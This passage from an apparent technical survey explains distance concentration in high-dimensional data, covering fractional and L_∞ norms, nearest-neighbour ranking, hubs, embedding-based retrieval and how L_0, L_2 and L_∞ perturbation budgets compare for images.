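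In the counterexample, every coordinate comes from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, centred at 1 and −1, each with variance 1. Distances are measured from the origin, which lies midway between the two clusters. The relative spread of these distances is higher for p between 8 and 30 than for any fractional p, so raising p into this range separates them better than lowering it below 1.

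A counterexample doesn't require two clusters. The difference between two normal coordinates is also normal, so c_p is easy to compute for distances between normally distributed points. The table compares these values with those for the uniform cube and the two-cluster counterexample.

| p | Uniform points | Normal points | Two clusters, from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
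| 1/2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 1.69 | 1.11 |

For normally distributed points, L_4 distances are more spread out than L_1 distances, and L_8 distances are more spread out than those for any fractional p. Because normal coordinates have no upper limit, raising them to the eighth power makes the few largest ones dominate the sum, and these vary considerably from one pair of points to the next. Uniform coordinates cannot exceed 1, so no small group of them can dominate the sum in the same way.

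Mirkes and colleagues simulated only uniformly distributed points and conjectured from the results that a smaller p almost always gives more contrast "in general case". The table shows that this conjecture fails for the normal distribution.

It also fails for some real data. François and colleagues re-examined two datasets that Aggarwal and colleagues had used. For the segmentation data, the relative contrast rises between p = 1 and p = 2. For the breast cancer data, it is consistently higher for large p than for fractional p. Yet in the label test above, the number of matches on the breast cancer data fell from 5,299 with L_0.1 to 4,172 with L_10, so small values of p must have done well on these data for some reason other than contrast.

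François and colleagues suggested that the reason is often the noise. If every coordinate has a small, normally distributed error with the same variance, the Euclidean nearest neighbour is the point most likely to be the true source of the query. If instead the noise badly corrupts a few coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged, those few dominate the Euclidean distance, because squaring inflates large differences. A small p reduces their influence.

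They demonstrated this with 600 photographs of 200 people, three of each person. They turned random pixels black or white, used each photograph in turn as the query, and gave a point to every norm for which the nearest neighbour showed the same person. After all 600 queries, L_1/2 had the most points. They then ran a shorter test, with ten queries, 100 times. L_1/2 won 86 of these runs and L_1 won ten, while L_2 and the higher norms won none. Fractional norms also gave lower errors than L_2 in predicting house prices and the composition of wine, meat and apples from data with bursts of noise.

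These results favour small p for one kind of noise. François and colleagues concluded that people should use a fractional norm when it measures similarity better for the task, not to reduce distance concentration.

### L_∞ and the largest coordinate

The formula c_p/√d does not cover L_∞, because the largest coordinate is not a sum. Letting p grow in the formula is not safe either, because it applies only when d is large for the chosen p. The L_∞ distance needs a separate calculation using extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random numbers.

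Suppose that the differences between two points are d independent normal numbers with variance 1. Their largest absolute value is close to √(2 ln d), where ln is the natural logarithm. Biau and Mason quote the standard limit law for the largest of many normal numbers, which they need for the farthest of many points. Applied to coordinates instead of points, it implies that the largest value varies with a standard deviation of about 1.28/√(2 ln d). Dividing this by the typical size gives a relative spread of about

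0.64 / ln d.

For normal points, the relative spread of L_∞ distances shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the number of coordinates, while that of L_2 distances shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root, which grows much faster. With 3,072 coordinates, the relative spread is about 8% for L_∞ and 1.3% for L_2. With 150,528 coordinates, the figures are about 5% and 0.18%. L_∞ distances between normal points also become nearly equal eventually, but more slowly than any other L_p distances.

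For uniform coordinates, by contrast, the largest coordinate difference between two random points in the cube falls short of 1 by an amount that shrinks as 1/√d. The relative spread is about 0.46/√d, a little less than for L_4. If the query is a corner of the cube, as in the analysis of Aggarwal and colleagues, the relative spread is only about 1/d, or 0.03% for 3,072 coordinates. L_∞ is by far the most concentrated norm in this case.

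The spread of L_∞ distances thus depends almost entirely on the coordinates' extreme values, including whether they have a limit and how often they come close to it. A spread of 8% is less useful than it sounds because each distance depends on only one of the 3,072 coordinates, and that coordinate changes from pair to pair.

### A comparison on 37 classification problems

Aggarwal and colleagues ran their label test on a handful of datasets and did not test the results for statistical significance. Mirkes and colleagues repeated the test systematically on 25 databases from the same repository, which had 4 to 5,000 attributes and 90 to 130,064 cases. From these they derived 37 two-class problems. In each problem, they classified every case by its 11 nearest neighbours, using p = 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 10 and infinity.

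They used the data unchanged, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They measured success by the share of correct answers, the number of neighbours with the right label, and the sum of the success rates for the two classes. The three versions of the data and three measures gave nine comparisons of the eight distances. The shares of correct answers on unchanged data were as follows.

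| p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems where it was best | 3 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Problems where it was worst | 13 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Problems where it was not significantly different from the best | 29 | 31 | 34 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 33 | 30 |

Values of p in the middle of the range classified best, but on most problems the differences were too small to matter. The value p = 0.01 was worst almost as often as L_∞, although it should have been among the best if higher contrast led to better classification.

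Mirkes and colleagues ranked the eight distances on each problem and used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks across problems differed by more than chance would explain. The ranks differed significantly in all nine comparisons. L_1 had the best average rank in six of them and L_1/2 in the other three. But a follow-up test of individual pairs found no significant difference between any two of L_1/2, L_1 and L_2 in any of the nine.

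The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a more sensitive test that compares two methods at a time across all the problems, qualifies that verdict. It showed no significant difference between L_1/2 and L_1 in most comparisons, but L_2 was usually slightly worse than both. For the share of correct answers, a difference between L_1 and L_2 at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance with a probability of 0.0064 on unchanged data and 0.0017 on standardised data. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because Mirkes and colleagues did not adjust them for the number of tests they ran, and 13 of the 37 problems come from just two databases. It still points to a small advantage for L_1 over L_2 and no further gain from lowering p below 1.

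The comparison is a limited test of high dimension because only five of its 37 problems have more than 100 attributes. Its results are more useful for choosing p for ordinary tables of data than for images with thousands of coordinates.

### Very small p and coordinates that are exactly zero

For any fixed p, the relative spread falls as 1/√d, but a user could try to offset this by choosing a smaller p as d grows. This doesn't help for uniform points, because c_p never exceeds 1.12. For other distributions, c_p might grow without limit as p shrinks, in which case a small enough p could compensate for any d.

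Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025) settled when this can happen in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*. They consider vectors with independent, identically distributed coordinates whose tails are not too heavy. The chance that the L_p length of such a vector exceeds its typical value (dμ)^(1/p) by more than a fraction δ is at most exp(−d · Λ), where Λ is a positive number that depends on p, δ and the distribution. A similar bound holds for lengths that fall short. The bounds hold for every p if the coordinates are bounded, but only for p up to 2 if they are normally distributed. The answer depends on whether Λ can shrink to zero along with p.

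A smaller p cannot keep distances apart if the coordinates are rarely very close to zero. The precise condition is that the mean of |x|^(−y) is finite for some positive y, which uniform and normal coordinates satisfy. Tyukin and colleagues prove that Λ then stays above a fixed positive number however small p becomes, so the exponential bound still applies. For coordinates uniform between −1 and 1, they give an explicit formula for the limit of small p. By this formula, with 3,072 coordinates, the chance that a length differs from the typical value by more than 10% is below one in a million.

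The lengths of uniform vectors concentrate even as p approaches 0. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound on the same chance, but that bound becomes useless in this limit. The weakness of the bound was earlier mistaken for a sign that very small p might keep lengths apart.

The exception arises when coordinates are exactly zero with positive probability. In the simplest example of Tyukin and colleagues, every coordinate is either 0 or a fixed number r. If k of the coordinates are non-zero, the L_p length is

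r · k^(1/p).

Suppose both values are equally likely and each vector has 10,000 coordinates. Then k is about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, or 1% of the mean. For p = 1, the lengths also vary by about 1%. For p = 0.01, the formula raises k to the 100th power, so a vector with 5,050 non-zero coordinates is 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times as long as one with 5,000. In this example c_p equals 1/p, so if p shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the lengths never become nearly equal as d grows.

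Tyukin and colleagues prove that the same happens for every distribution with a positive probability of an exact zero, apart from the trivial case in which all coordinates have the same size. You can make the chance that a length falls within a given percentage of its typical value as small as you like by choosing a high enough dimension and then a small enough p. For small p, the length depends almost entirely on the L_0 count, and the power 1/p enormously magnifies small differences in that count.

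The difference between two points in a coordinate is zero only when they have exactly the same value there. This is common for yes-or-no attributes and for word counts, where most words are missing from most documents. It almost never happens with continuous measurements, and differences close to zero are not enough to keep distances apart. When Tyukin and colleagues replaced the value 0 in their example with 0.001, simulations with 500,000 vectors showed the lengths becoming nearly equal again as the dimension rose. If both values are equally likely, the constant c_p then approaches about 3.5 as p approaches 0, instead of growing without limit.

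They also show that for any bounded distribution there is another one, arbitrarily close to it, that belongs to the exception. Setting the tiniest coordinates to exactly zero is enough. They see this as a way to encode data so that distances stay apart. But a change that small adds no information about which points are similar, and the extra spread can be uninformative. In the two-value example, the length increases with k for every p above 0, so L_0.01 and L_2 put the vectors in exactly the same order.

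Tyukin and colleagues caution that in large samples, vectors fall into groups of nearly equal length when p is small, which is itself a form of concentration. The L_0 count is a whole number between 0 and d, so if there are more points than possible counts, some points must share a count and therefore have nearly the same length. A million two-value vectors in 3,072 dimensions have only about 270 different counts. Their lengths split into that many groups, and a typical group contains several thousand vectors that length cannot distinguish.

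## When do distances in high dimension still carry information?

A distance is informative if the points that belong with a query, such as other photographs of the same person, tend to be nearer to it than the rest. This can happen even when all the distances are nearly equal, because a ranking depends only on which distances are smaller. The differences between distances can be small, as long as they are larger than the random noise in them.

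### Contrast and ranking

Relative contrast can't measure how good a ranking is, because raising every distance to the same positive power changes the contrast but not the ranking, as squaring did in the example of the shops. If the farthest point is R times as far away as the nearest, raising all distances to the k-th power turns this ratio into R^k. For a million noise images of 32 by 32 pixels, R is about 1.1, so the contrast is about 0.1. Raising the distances to the 50th power increases the ratio to about 117 and the contrast to about 116, yet every image keeps its place in the ranking. Taking roots instead can make the contrast as small as you like.

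The relative spread has the same defect, since raising distances to the k-th power multiplies a small spread by about k. Kumari and Jayaram (2016), in *Measuring Concentration of Distances*, also criticise both numbers. They accept that these numbers show whether distances concentrate, but consider them unsuitable for comparing how fast distances concentrate under different distance functions.

Near-equal distances cause trouble when a search needs a distance cut-off. Two random noise images of 32 by 32 pixels are about 22.6 units apart in L_2, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Searching a collection of such images for everything within 22 units of one of them would return less than 1% of the collection, while searching within 23.2 units would return about 99%. *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Houle, Kriegel and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes such searches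 from a request for the ten nearest points, which needs no cut-off and can still work.

Houle and colleagues judge a distance only by how it ranks points, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For a given query, this is the probability that a random point from the query's own group is nearer than a random point from outside it. An AUC of 1 means that the whole group comes first, and 0.5 is what a random order would give. Raising the distances to a positive power or taking a root doesn't change the AUC, because their order stays the same.

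### Signal and noise in a two-class example

Suppose the data form two classes and every coordinate is independent and normal with variance σ². The class means differ by Δ in each of s informative coordinates and are equal in the other d − s.

For two points of the same class, the difference in each coordinate is normal with variance 2σ². Its square has mean 2σ² and standard deviation √8 · σ². Adding up d such squares gives a squared distance with mean 2dσ² and standard deviation σ²√(8d). If the points belong to different classes, each informative coordinate adds Δ² to the mean, and the standard deviation rises slightly. The gap between the two means, divided by the noise, is therefore

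sΔ² / (σ²√(8d)).

The ratio grows as √d when all coordinates are informative (s = d) and shrinks as 1/√d when s stays fixed. The table gives values for Δ = 0.5 and σ = 1. Its last column shows the AUC, averaged over queries and calculated with a normal approximation.

| Coordinates | Informative coordinates | Gap | Noise | Gap divided by noise | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 25 | 28 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
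| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 283 | 8.8 | almost 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 25 | 283 | 0.088 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 12,500 | 2,828 | 4.4 | 0.9998 |

With only 100 coordinates, all informative, a point of the query's class is nearer to the query than a point of another class in three comparisons out of four. The ranking becomes almost perfect after adding 9,900 coordinates that also differ between the classes, but little better than chance if the added coordinates are pure noise.

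In the first two rows, the typical distance between classes is 6% larger than the typical distance within a class. The distances are 15 and 14.1 for 100 coordinates, and 150 and 141 for 10,000. The scatter around these values falls from about 7% to about 0.7%, so the two groups of distances, which overlap heavily with 100 coordinates, hardly overlap with 10,000. Concentration helps here because the two groups concentrate around different values.

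In the last row, only 5% of the coordinates are informative, and the typical distances within and between classes differ by 0.3%. The ranking is still wrong in only about one comparison in 6,000, so anyone who judged these data by the contrast alone would probably reject them by mistake. In general, if s grows faster than √d but more slowly than d, the relative contrast for a fixed number of points falls to zero, and so does the ranking's error rate.

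### Clusters with relevant and irrelevant coordinates

Houle and colleagues' experiments follow the same pattern with more realistic data. They generated 10,000 points in 100 clusters, with between 10 and 640 coordinates. In a coordinate relevant to a cluster, its members were normally distributed around the cluster's own mean, with a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.8. In an irrelevant coordinate, the members' values were uniformly random between 0 and 1.

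Houle and colleagues made four series of datasets. In the first, every coordinate was relevant to every cluster. In the second, only the first ten coordinates were relevant, however many there were. The other two fell in between. In the third, each coordinate had an even chance of being relevant to a given cluster. The fourth had only ten clusters, and each coordinate was relevant to exactly one of them. The first two series also had correlated versions.

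Distances concentrated in all of these data, with the nearest distance growing much faster with dimension than the gap between the nearest and the farthest. But the quality of the rankings differed greatly. With 640 relevant coordinates the clusters were easy to separate, while with ten relevant and 630 irrelevant ones the average AUC stayed below 0.6, even after the improvement described next. Houle and colleagues concluded that ranking quality may depend on the number of relevant coordinates rather than on the total.

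Points can also be compared by the neighbours they share. Each point gets a list of its s nearest neighbours (this s is unrelated to the one above), and the similarity of two points is the share of neighbours their lists have in common. A single distance may be noisy, but a list of 100 neighbours combines many comparisons. This measure can't create information that the original ranking lacks, but it improved the rankings considerably when the original distance already separated the clusters to some degree. It usually worked best when s was about the size of a cluster or larger.

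The tests also included real images, with 5,620 handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels, 2,000 digits each described by 240 pixel averages, and 22,050 photographs of 205 objects, each described by 641 colour and texture features. In each dataset, Euclidean distances within and between classes formed two roughly bell-shaped distributions that overlapped only moderately. Using shared neighbours gave almost no further improvement for the photographs because the original distances already separated the objects very well.

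### Data that escape the theorem

In the examples so far, distances stay useful even though they become nearly equal. For some data, they don't become nearly equal at all. The theorem of Beyer and colleagues requires that the variance of the distances, once they are scaled to have mean 1, goes to 0 as d grows, and this condition can fail in several ways.

The simplest case is complete dependence between coordinates. Beyer and colleagues describe data in which all coordinates of a point have the same value, so all points lie on a diagonal line. The L_p distance between two such points is d^(1/p) times the difference between their values. Raising the dimension therefore multiplies all distances by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, the relative spread of the distances is 71% in any number of dimensions.

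One simulation placed a million points on a plane in a space of up to 100 dimensions by computing every coordinate as a weighted sum of the same two random numbers. As the number of dimensions grew, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest stayed about the same as for uniform points in one or two dimensions. For a million points in a unit square, that ratio is in the thousands.

Real data rarely lie exactly on a plane. Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When is 'nearest neighbour' meaningful*, studied linear latent variable models, a more realistic family in which a few hidden variables influence many coordinates and each coordinate also has its own noise. They proved that Euclidean distances in these models don't concentrate if enough of the dimensions are "relevant".

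A small example shows how much is enough. Let one hidden variable h contribute equally to a share r of the coordinates, and let every coordinate have independent noise, with h and the noise both normal with variance 1. For two points, the noise averages out over many coordinates, but the difference in h is the same in all the relevant ones and doesn't. The relative spread of the squared distance therefore tends to

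√2 · r / (1 + r).

This is 71% if h affects every coordinate and 13% if it affects one in ten. If h affects only a fixed number of coordinates, r tends to zero as d grows, and so does the spread. Dependence prevents concentration only if it extends across a fixed share of the coordinates. In the earlier correlated example, correlation fades within a few coordinates, so distances still concentrate.

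Spread of this kind is not always useful. In a collection of photographs, h could be the overall brightness, which affects every pixel. The distances would then vary a lot, but the nearest neighbour of a dark photograph of a cat might be a dark photograph of a car.

Durrant and Kabán also proved the converse theorem mentioned earlier, that distances in a large enough dataset become nearly equal only if their scaled variance vanishes. Lakshman and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Suppose D_max/D_min, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest, converges to 1. In a large enough dataset, the mean distance lies between the nearest and the farthest. Every distance divided by the mean then lies between D_min/D_max and D_max/D_min, which both tend to 1, so the scaled distances also tend to 1 and their variance vanishes. The last step needs an extra condition that Lakshman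 and colleagues leave out, because extremely large distances can keep the variance high even if they are too rare to appear in the dataset.

The converse guarantees only that the ratio of farthest to nearest distance doesn't tend to 1, and the ratio may still be close to 1. In the two-class example with all coordinates informative, the variance doesn't vanish, because some distances are 6% larger than others, but the ratio tends to only about 1.06.

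In the remaining exception, which Beyer and colleagues consider, the data form tight clusters and the query is certain to land inside one of them. The points of that cluster are then clearly nearer than all others. For instance, suppose you copy a 32 by 32 image of random noise and add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every colour value. The copy is about 2.8 units from the original in L_2, while unrelated noise images are about 22.6 units apart. Both distances grow as √d, so their ratio stays at about eight in any dimension.

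Beyer and colleagues add two qualifications. Distances within the cluster become nearly equal again, so a search should return the whole cluster instead of its nearest member. If the query can fall outside every cluster, choosing the nearest cluster may be as arbitrary as choosing the nearest point was before.

### The intrinsic dimension of real data

The points on a plane in the earlier simulation had up to 100 coordinates but varied in only two independent directions. The number of such directions is the intrinsic dimension. For real data we have to estimate it, for example from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the intrinsic dimension is m, doubling the radius of a small ball around a point multiplies the number of neighbours inside it by about 2^m.

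In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) estimated the intrinsic dimension of 50 real datasets and recorded how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours had a different label from the point. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Data | Coordinates | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Neighbours with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 8 by 8 pixels | 64 | 9.6 | 4.4% |
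| Handwritten digits, pixel averages | 240 | 11.8 | 4.9% |
| Ovarian cancer measurements | 15,154 | 9.6 | 16% |
| Newsgroup messages, word counts | 7,827 | 3,226 | 52% |

For both sets of digits, about 95% of the nearest neighbours show the same digit as the query, compared with about 10% of images picked at random. Distances between these images are therefore informative. The low intrinsic dimension helps explain this, since the relative spread of L_2 distances is 19% in a 10-dimensional cube but about 7% in a 64-dimensional one.

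The newsgroup messages show that intrinsic dimension is not always low. An estimate of 3,226 from about 2,000 messages can't be accurate, but the true value is probably not small. Even so, nearly half of the neighbours come from the right one of 20 newsgroups, while random choice would give about 5%. (For these data Radovanović and colleagues used the cosine distance, which compares directions instead of positions.)

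A nearest-neighbour classifier also needs less data when the intrinsic dimension is low. In general, the amount it needs grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, d. *A New Look at Nearest Neighbours* (2016) analyses classification after a random projection, which replaces the coordinates with fewer random combinations of them. The exponent then depends on a measure of the data's geometric complexity, which can be much smaller than d when the data lie on a plane or a smooth surface.

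Estimates of intrinsic dimension can mislead, however. Beyer and colleagues gave the example of data at random corners of a cube. Because the corners are isolated points, their fractal dimension, one common definition of dimension, is 0, yet they are among the worst data for nearest-neighbour search. Beyer and colleagues also tried and failed to estimate the fractal dimension of two real datasets. The method counts how many grid cells contain data, and after a single division of each coordinate, most points already had a cell to themselves.

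### Hubs

In high dimension, a few points may be among the nearest neighbours of a great many others. Radovanović and colleagues call such points hubs. For each point, they count how many other points have it among their k nearest neighbours. This count always averages k, because every point has exactly k nearest neighbours, but it can vary widely from point to point.

They drew 10,000 random points, set k to 5 and measured the skewness of the counts. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few counts are far above the rest.

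| Dimension | Skewness, uniform points | Skewness, normal points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 19.2 |

*Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data* (2009) explains why some points are among the nearest neighbours of many others. These points lie a little closer to the centre of the data, which in high dimension brings them closer to almost all other points. For uniformly distributed points, the correlation between a point's distance from the centre and the number of times it appears among other points' nearest neighbours was −0.02 in three dimensions, −0.80 in 20 and −0.87 in 100.

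A calculation for normal points with mean 0 and variance 1 shows why this matters so much. The squared distance from a query y to a data point x is

‖y‖² + ‖x‖² − 2x·y,

where x·y is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The first term is the same for every data point, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second depends on how far x is from the centre and is the same for every query. Only the third depends on how x and y match. Across data points, the second term has variance 2d and the third about 4d. A third of the variation that decides the ranking therefore has nothing to do with the query, however large d becomes. For uniform points the share is a sixth, which fits their lower skewness.

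With 10,000 normally distributed points, k = 5 and very high d, a point with an average value of ‖x‖² appears in about 0.3 neighbour lists, while one whose ‖x‖² is two standard deviations below average appears in about 45. A central position gives no such advantage in three dimensions, because nearly every query has points right next to it.

Real data have hubs too, but fewer than you would expect from their number of coordinates. Across the 50 datasets, the skewness correlated at 0.62 with the number of coordinates and at 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension. Radovanović and colleagues also shuffled the values of each coordinate among the points, which keeps each coordinate's distribution but destroys the dependence between coordinates. This raised the skewness for the 8 by 8 digits from 1.1 to 3.8. Because real data usually form clusters, their hubs tend to lie near the centre of a cluster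 rather than the centre of the whole dataset.

A hub does little harm if it belongs to the same class as the points that have it as a near neighbour, but otherwise it gives many queries a neighbour from the wrong class. Radovanović and colleagues found that giving less weight to such "bad" hubs made nearest-neighbour classification more accurate on several datasets. High dimension concentrated the wrong-class neighbours in a few hubs, but their overall share was almost unrelated to intrinsic dimension (correlation about 0.03). That share depended mainly on how often clusters in the data contained points of different classes (correlation 0.85).

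*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) calls hubs that arise purely from distance concentration "nuisance hubs", because they are not guaranteed to resemble the points that have them as nearest neighbors. The paper distinguishes them from the hubs among a language model's predictions, which it identifies as frequent words that suit the context.

### Search in learned embeddings

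Many search systems now use a neural network to turn each text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network has learned to make similar for related items, instead of comparing raw pixels or word counts. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020) note that people often run nearest-neighbour classifiers on such features to avoid the problems of high dimension. Yet embeddings are also high-dimensional, with text embeddings commonly having between 768 and 3,072 coordinates.

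*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* warns that this can harm systems in which a language model answers from retrieved passages. These systems usually rank passages by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For vectors of length 1, the squared L_2 distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures give the same ranking. For independent random vectors centred on zero, the cosine typically differs from zero by about 1/√d. When d is large, the best and second-best matches therefore have almost the same score, and a small change to the query can swap them. In simulations with 500 random points and up to 10,000 dimensions, the paper found falling contrast, unstable rankings and hubs.

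The experiments use only synthetic data, so they show what would happen if embeddings were random. For trained embeddings, the same 1/√d law can make related texts easier to distinguish from unrelated ones. With 768 coordinates, the cosines of unrelated random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.036, and the highest among a million of them is about 0.17, so a related passage with a cosine of 0.3 would stand out. With 3,072 coordinates, the highest chance value falls to about 0.09, and a passage with the same cosine of 0.3 would stand out even more. As in the two-class example, the outcome depends on whether the signal shrinks along with the noise. Real embeddings often favour certain directions, which raises the cosines of unrelated texts as well.

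Lakshman and colleagues measured real embeddings from ColBERT, a model that represents a text by a set of vectors, roughly one for each word. For every query vector in five standard collections of texts and questions, they computed the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest. The lowest ratio in each collection ranged from 1.91 to 2.59. For a million independent normal points with 768 coordinates, the dimension they give for ColBERT, the ratio would be about 1.24. The distances between these embeddings are much less concentrated than those between random points. But the ratio depends on whether one squares the distances, and it doesn't measure whether the nearest text answers the question.

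When a text has several vectors, contrast also depends on how the system combines their distances. ColBERT takes each vector of the query, finds the nearest vector in the document, and adds up these distances. Lakshman and colleagues prove that this sum keeps its contrast if the individual vectors have enough contrast and two further conditions hold, as they did in all five collections. Averaging the distances over all pairs of vectors can destroy the contrast. In their counterexample, every document contains the opposite of each of its vectors, so the cosines cancel and all documents get the same average.

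Sparse embeddings have tens of thousands of coordinates, nearly all of them zero. Distances between them keep their contrast if a few coordinates account for most of each vector's magnitude and the query and the documents share some of those coordinates often enough. The first condition alone isn't sufficient, because if no two vectors share their large coordinates, they are all about equally far apart.

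Lakshman and colleagues also show that distances can have contrast and still carry little information. Suppose a shop adds a penalty to the distance of every product that doesn't match a filter, such as free shipping. They prove that a large enough penalty restores contrast even when the original distances have none. In their simulation with vectors of length 1, a penalty of 8.1 was enough. But the products that pass the filter receive no penalty, so their distances are as close together as before.

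Contrast affects how well fast search methods work. Lakshman and colleagues tested two popular ones, HNSW, which follows links between neighbouring points, and IVF, which searches only the most promising groups of points. They used each method to search a million vectors for the ten nearest to each of 1,000 queries. Both methods missed more of the true neighbours as the dimension rose when the vectors had independent normal coordinates, but continued to find them when the vectors formed five distinct clusters. The test did not measure whether the nearest vectors were relevant to the query.

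For independent coordinates, the loss was already noticeable in 32 dimensions. Studies cited by Lakshman and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of 12 to 19 for image embeddings with 128 to 512 coordinates, and 20 to 60 for text embeddings. Lakshman and colleagues therefore argue that low intrinsic dimension alone doesn't explain why search in embeddings works so well. Clusters are plausibly part of the explanation, because embeddings with the same intrinsic dimension can differ greatly in how clearly they separate related items from unrelated ones.

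## What do L_0, L_2 and L_∞ budgets allow in a high-dimensional image?

Distance concentration applies to independent points, whereas an attacker starts from the original image and changes it slightly. Like the noisy copy in the previous section, the altered image stays much closer to the original than unrelated images do, at any resolution. If every colour value of a 32 by 32 noise image moves by 8/255, the L_2 distance to the original is 1.74, while the distance to other noise images is about 22.6. Dimension still affects how much change a given budget allows, and the effect differs greatly between norms.

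### Distances to other images

A perturbation unrelated to another image hardly changes the L_2 distance to it, because in high dimension the perturbation is almost at right angles to the line between the two images. If the images are 22.6 apart and the perturbation has L_2 norm 1.74, then by Pythagoras the distance becomes √(22.6² + 1.74²), an increase of about 0.07.

Concentration can still matter for a model that classifies by comparing distances. Suppose a query is 22.4 units from the nearest stored image and 22.6 units from an image of another class, and these two images are 22.6 units apart. Moving the query 0.2 units in the direction from the first image to the second makes them equally near, and a slightly longer step changes the predicted class. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of models by their resistance to perturbations, uses an L_2 budget of 0.5 for images of this size,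 more than twice the 0.2 units in this example.

Noise images have no real classes, so the example is weak evidence about photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes lie in real images, using the L_∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. It covered four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and part of a collection of larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet). The table compares the smallest of these distances with the usual budget.

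| Collection | Usual L_∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The last two collections had a few exceptions, all duplicates or very noisy pictures. Test images were slightly farther still from training images of other classes.

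A ratio above 2 means no altered image can be within budget of two images from different classes. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier then exists in principle. If every two classes are at least 2r apart, an image altered by up to r stays within r of its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least r from every other class. Assigning it to the nearest class is therefore always correct, except for ties at exactly r.

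The proof needs the distance to every possible member of a class, but a collection contains only some of them. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out a related gap. Separation limits how close an image can be to other classes, but not how far it can be from other images in its own class. An image can therefore be much farther than the budget from every other class and still have a nearest neighbour with the wrong label.

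The measurements also don't carry over to L_2, because an L_∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees only an L_2 distance of at least 0.212, below the L_2 budget of 0.5. Photographs of different objects differ in far more than one colour value, so their L_2 distances are no doubt much larger, but the table doesn't show by how much.

Still, the classes are too far apart in L_∞ distance for crowding to explain why models fail. An ordinary network in the same study classified 93.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none after L_∞ perturbations of up to 0.031. The nearest training image of another class was about seven times that far away.

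### Two changes with the same L_2 length

The gap between norms, unlike distance concentration, applies directly to perturbations. In a 32 by 32 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, one attacker changes every colour value by 8/255, faintly altering the whole picture. Another attacker turns a single black pixel white.

| Change | L_0 (pixels) | L_2 | L_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
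| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |

The two changes have nearly the same L_2 length, but differ by a factor of 1,024 in L_0 and about 32 in L_∞. An L_2 budget of 1.74 permits both. An L_∞ budget of 8/255 permits only the first, and an L_0 budget of one pixel permits only the second.

If every colour value moves by ε, each pixel adds 3ε² to the squared L_2 length, while a pixel that turns from black to white adds 3. Changing every colour value by ε therefore has the same L_2 length as turning a fraction ε² of the pixels from black to white. For ε = 8/255, that is about one pixel in 1,016, or about 49 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

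The next table compares three budgets from published tests on 32 by 32 colour images. The L_0 budget comes from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of how to measure resistance to changes in a few pixels. The other columns give the most each budget allows if the original colours leave enough room for the changes.

| Budget | Most pixels changed | Longest L_2 length | Largest change to one colour value |
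|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ of 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| L_2 of 0.5 | 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L_0 of 20 pixels | 20 | 7.7 | 1 |

None of these budgets allows every change that another allows. The L_∞ budget allows changes with an L_2 norm more than three times the L_2 budget's limit, but the L_2 budget lets a single colour value change sixteen times as much as the L_∞ budget does.

Each budget resembles a different kind of real change. Rounding errors and small shifts in exposure change the whole image by a limited amount, as an L_∞ budget allows. Dead pixels, dust and scratches completely ruin a few places, as an L_0 budget allows. A small sticker does too, but an L_0 budget also lets an attacker scatter the changed pixels.

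L_2 suits random sensor noise best, because the L_2 length of such noise is nearly the same in every image. The noise in the earlier copy had an L_2 length of about 2.8. A typical sample of that noise contains a few values near 0.2, so an L_∞ budget large enough to cover it would allow every colour value to change by about 0.2.

### What happens at higher resolution

Dividing an L_2 length by √d gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per colour value. The table gives it in steps of 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

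| L_2 budget | Change per value, 32 by 32 (d = 3,072) | Change per value, 224 by 224 (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 steps | 0.33 steps |
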